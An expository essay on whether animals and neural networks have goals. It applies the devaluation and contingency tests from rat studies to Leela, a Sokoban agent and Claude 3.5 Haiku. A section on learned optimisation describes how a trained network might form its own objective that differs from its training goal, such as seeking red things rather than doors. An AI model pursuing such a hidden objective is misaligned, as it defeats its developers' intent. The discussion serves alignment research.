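The standard criteria for goal-directed action come from the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what its outcome is worth to the animal now and on the animal's belief that the action produces that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the desire criterion and the belief criterion. The animal must also combine the two when it decides, and *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* points out that an agent can have both kinds of knowledge and still fail to do this.

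Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal's action depends on its desire for the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one reward, say the pellets, and offers it the lever and chain again. Neither delivers anything during this test, so the animal can't learn from receiving an unwanted pellet that pressing is no longer worthwhile. If its pressing depends on the current value of the pellets, it should switch to the chain.

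Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, explain that surroundings an animal associates with food can themselves motivate it to act. The second action controls for this effect. A rat that had merely become less excited by the box would press the lever and pull the chain less. Only a rat that knows which action brings which food should stop pressing the lever but keep pulling the chain.

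Contingency degradation tests belief by making the action pointless while leaving the food as attractive as before. Suppose a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which the rat presses and in none of the others. The experimenter adds free pellets until one also arrives in 5% of the seconds without a press. Pressing now gains the rat nothing. If the free pellets become even more frequent, each press reduces the food the rat can expect. Balleine reports in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that rats and people are very sensitive to such changes and adjust only the action whose consequences have changed.

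This second test is easier to pass without a goal. An animal with only cached values could also learn to press less, because the cached value of doing something else should rise while the free pellets are arriving. Liljeholm (2021) objects more broadly that theories of goal-directed behaviour conflate contingency with reward. In the lever example, pressing stops controlling pellet delivery and stops being worthwhile at the same time, so the drop in pressing could reflect either change.

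With long practice, actions become habits and are no longer sensitive to changes in the outcome's value or in whether the action produces it. Balleine and his colleagues found a similar effect in rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, the mediodorsal thalamus or the rear part of the dorsomedial striatum. These rats kept responding as if neither the food's worth nor the lever's effect had changed. In overtrained rats, silencing a neighbouring region, the dorsolateral striatum, restored sensitivity. Failing a sensitivity test doesn't prove that an action is a habit, though, because a confused or forgetful animal would fail too.

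Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal plans. In the small maze, the chooser with a successor representation would pass and so count as goal-directed, although it had cached its forecast of where each turn leads.

### What a network would have to do

To test a network for desire, a researcher has to change what an outcome is worth without retraining the network and see whether it switches to another outcome. The coloured Sokoban targets proposed earlier would allow this. If the network has no input that specifies what an outcome is worth, the researcher could alter the activations that represent that worth, but she would have to find them first.

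A test for belief keeps the value of the outcome the same but makes the action irrelevant to whether it happens. For example, a Sokoban level could include a conveyor belt that carries one box onto its target whether or not the agent pushes it. An agent that pushes boxes to fill targets should leave that box alone to save steps, while one that has only learned to push boxes towards targets would push it anyway. The agent would need to have learned what conveyors do from other layouts during training.

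*Actions and Habits* adds the condition that a change in an outcome's value must affect behaviour through the link between action and outcome. This is unusually easy to check in networks. A network might avoid a devalued red target just because it had learned to steer away from red. To rule this out, a researcher could block the activity that represents the route to the target and test again. If the devaluation still has its full effect, that effect does not depend on the plan.

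Leela has passed something like the test of belief, since it stopped choosing the winning move on the altered boards that Jenner and colleagues used for patching. They selected the boards for this effect, so the result shows only that Leela can respond this way. Nobody has tested it for desire, which would require making checkmate worth less, and no board position does that. When Leela's look-ahead is overridden, this resembles a failure to combine an action's outcome with the value of that outcome.

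### Place cells organised around a goal

Recordings from the hippocampus show that some cells represent a goal's location and update when the goal moves. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded 456 place cells from five rats on the honeycomb maze. The rat waits and looks around on each platform, so the researchers could compare a cell's firing across all headings, including those away from the goal.

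In 142 of the cells (31%), firing depended on the angle between the rat's heading and a particular point in the room. If we draw an arrow at each location to show the heading at which such a cell fires most, the arrows converge, often on that point. Ormond and O'Keefe call the point a convergence sink. The sinks were spread across the maze and beyond its edge, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. When the same rats foraged for scattered food, only 13% of cells had sinks, and these did not cluster at the old goal.

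Together, these cells fired most when a rat faced the goal, and less the further it turned away. That would be enough to solve the task. If one platform lies 30 degrees off the direction of the goal and another 90 degrees off, the cells fire more when the rat faces the first, so it only has to step towards that one. It could do this without representing anything that happens after the step.

The researchers then moved the goal. They guided each rat to the new one over a few easy trials, then recorded it finding its own way there. In the four rats that learned the change within a session, the sinks clustered around the new goal. Most were new sinks that replaced old ones, but 28 cells had a sink both before and after, and 64% of these sinks moved towards the new goal. The place fields hardly moved, so the goal signal changes faster than the map of places.

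Before wrong choices, the cells fired less when the rat faced the goal. This difference was already present in the four seconds before the next platforms began to rise. Ormond and O'Keefe recorded the cells but did not manipulate them, so the weaker firing may not have caused the errors. Before errors, the rats also spent more time looking away from the goal, as if distracted, and distraction could have separately weakened the firing and led to the wrong choice.

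The experiment comes closer to the desire criterion than most, since the signal followed the place currently worth reaching. But ordinary relearning could explain the change, as it could for the sweeps on the same maze. A devaluation test would need two goals with different foods. The experimenter would feed the rat one food until it was full, then see whether the sinks and the rat both favoured the goal with the other food before the rat had visited either goal.

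### Cells that come to predict reward

In *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed cells in seven mice for weeks. A mouse touched a lit square on a screen, waited a few seconds, and then chose between that square and another. If it chose the other square, it got strawberry milkshake at the back of the box. Early on, some cells fired while the mouse was drinking. Over the weeks, the share of these cells fell, and more cells fired when the mouse was at the screen or on its way to the milkshake.

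Some individual cells made this shift. Of 225 reward cells that the researchers could track, 47 (21%) fired earlier and earlier relative to the reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 28 of these, firing shifted so far that they became cells for the screen or the approach. Shifts in the other direction were no more common than expected by chance.

Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the shift with a model of cached learning, so it need not mean that these cells had begun to anticipate the milkshake. The model's agent passes through seven states from the screen to the reward port, then receives a reward in the eighth. The prediction error first appears at the reward and moves back towards the screen as the earlier states gain value. The error also pulls the model's place fields towards wherever it occurs, so they move back with it. The shift disappeared when the model gave almost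 no weight to future value (a discount factor γ below 0.1).

A cell that fires at the screen in this way predicts reward because reward has usually followed. The experiment does not show that it would fire less in a mouse that was no longer thirsty. *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps* comes a little closer to testing this. Mice ran along a virtual track for water, which the researchers then withheld. For a few laps the mice kept licking just before the usual spot. As their expectation fell, the hippocampal map of the track changed, although the track was the same. The map therefore depends on what the animal currently expects, but the mice had learned from experience that the water was gone.

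Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found another form of goal coding. When a hidden reward on a virtual track changed location, some cells shifted their firing to stay at the same position relative to it. The resulting firing sequences covered the whole task, including the stretch after the reward. Such a code records the animal's position relative to something valuable, which is useful for remembering a trip as well as for planning one.

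### Learned optimisation

Researchers who worry about goals in artificial networks often start from the definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, an optimiser is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

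Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. It usually produces a network that does its job well without searching for anything. Learned optimisation, or mesa-optimisation, occurs when the trained network is an optimiser too. That network then has its own objective, which the programmers did not write and which may differ from the one they trained it on.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second agent would navigate just as skilfully, but to the wrong place. A probe for the agent's planned route couldn't distinguish the two agents in the training mazes, because both routes would end at the same square. In the new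 maze, it could distinguish them before either took a step.

Jenner and colleagues cite this work because learned optimisation could bring new risks, and they suggest that networks like Leela might be good for studying it on a small scale. Look-ahead is one part of a learned optimiser, but nobody has found an explicit objective that Leela uses to rank lines of play. It is also hard to describe the competition between routes in the Sokoban network as scoring plans against a represented objective.

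Finding such an objective might not settle the matter either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Behaviour alone is an even poorer guide, because one can describe anything, even a bottle cap, as pursuing the objective of behaving as it does.

### A rhyme word as a goal

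When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a line of verse that leads to "rabbit", it has that word as a target, and the target shapes the words before it. This is weak evidence of a goal that persists across situations, because the target comes from the prompt and serves only one line, and steering can replace it with "green". Knowing the target helps us predict the next few words, but not what Haiku will do in an unrelated task, such as writing a recipe.

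A winning line in chess lasts an even shorter time, because Leela computes it for one position and starts again on the next. Only the weights carry over. They favour winning moves in a great many positions, but a large enough stock of cached patterns could do the same. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be a single pattern of activity that helps set the local targets in many different tasks, so that changing it would redirect the network's choices in all of them.

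Some would say that this standard is too strict, and that a system which flexibly pursues even a local target is already goal-directed to a limited degree. The animal criteria give this view some support, because neither specifies how long a goal must last. A rat pressing a lever for one pellet can meet both. People's goals are often just as brief. For example, someone who reaches for a cup will stop when they find it empty.

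*GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour in people, goes further and suggests that even the criteria of belief and desire may carry "unnecessary theoretical overhead". It also mentions a view on which goals define what an individual pursues, whether or not the individual is aware of them. On a view like that, there is little reason to deny that a network has a small goal if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same end.

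This seems right, provided that "flexibly" is measurable. The Sokoban agent gives the best evidence of flexibly pursuing a goal, because it builds another route to a target when a wall blocks the first. The evidence for Haiku is weaker, because its lines sometimes led up to a new target word poorly. Theta sweeps that follow food out of a rat's reach are weaker evidence still, since they show what interests the rat but not that it expects to reach the food.

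A devaluation test for rhymes would be simple to run. A researcher could ask for a couplet, give the first line, and then say that the second line must not rhyme. If the activity for "rabbit" faded, or stayed but no longer led the line towards the word, the target would depend on whether a rhyme was still wanted. If the line still led to "rabbit", the model would be acting like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food it earns has been devalued.
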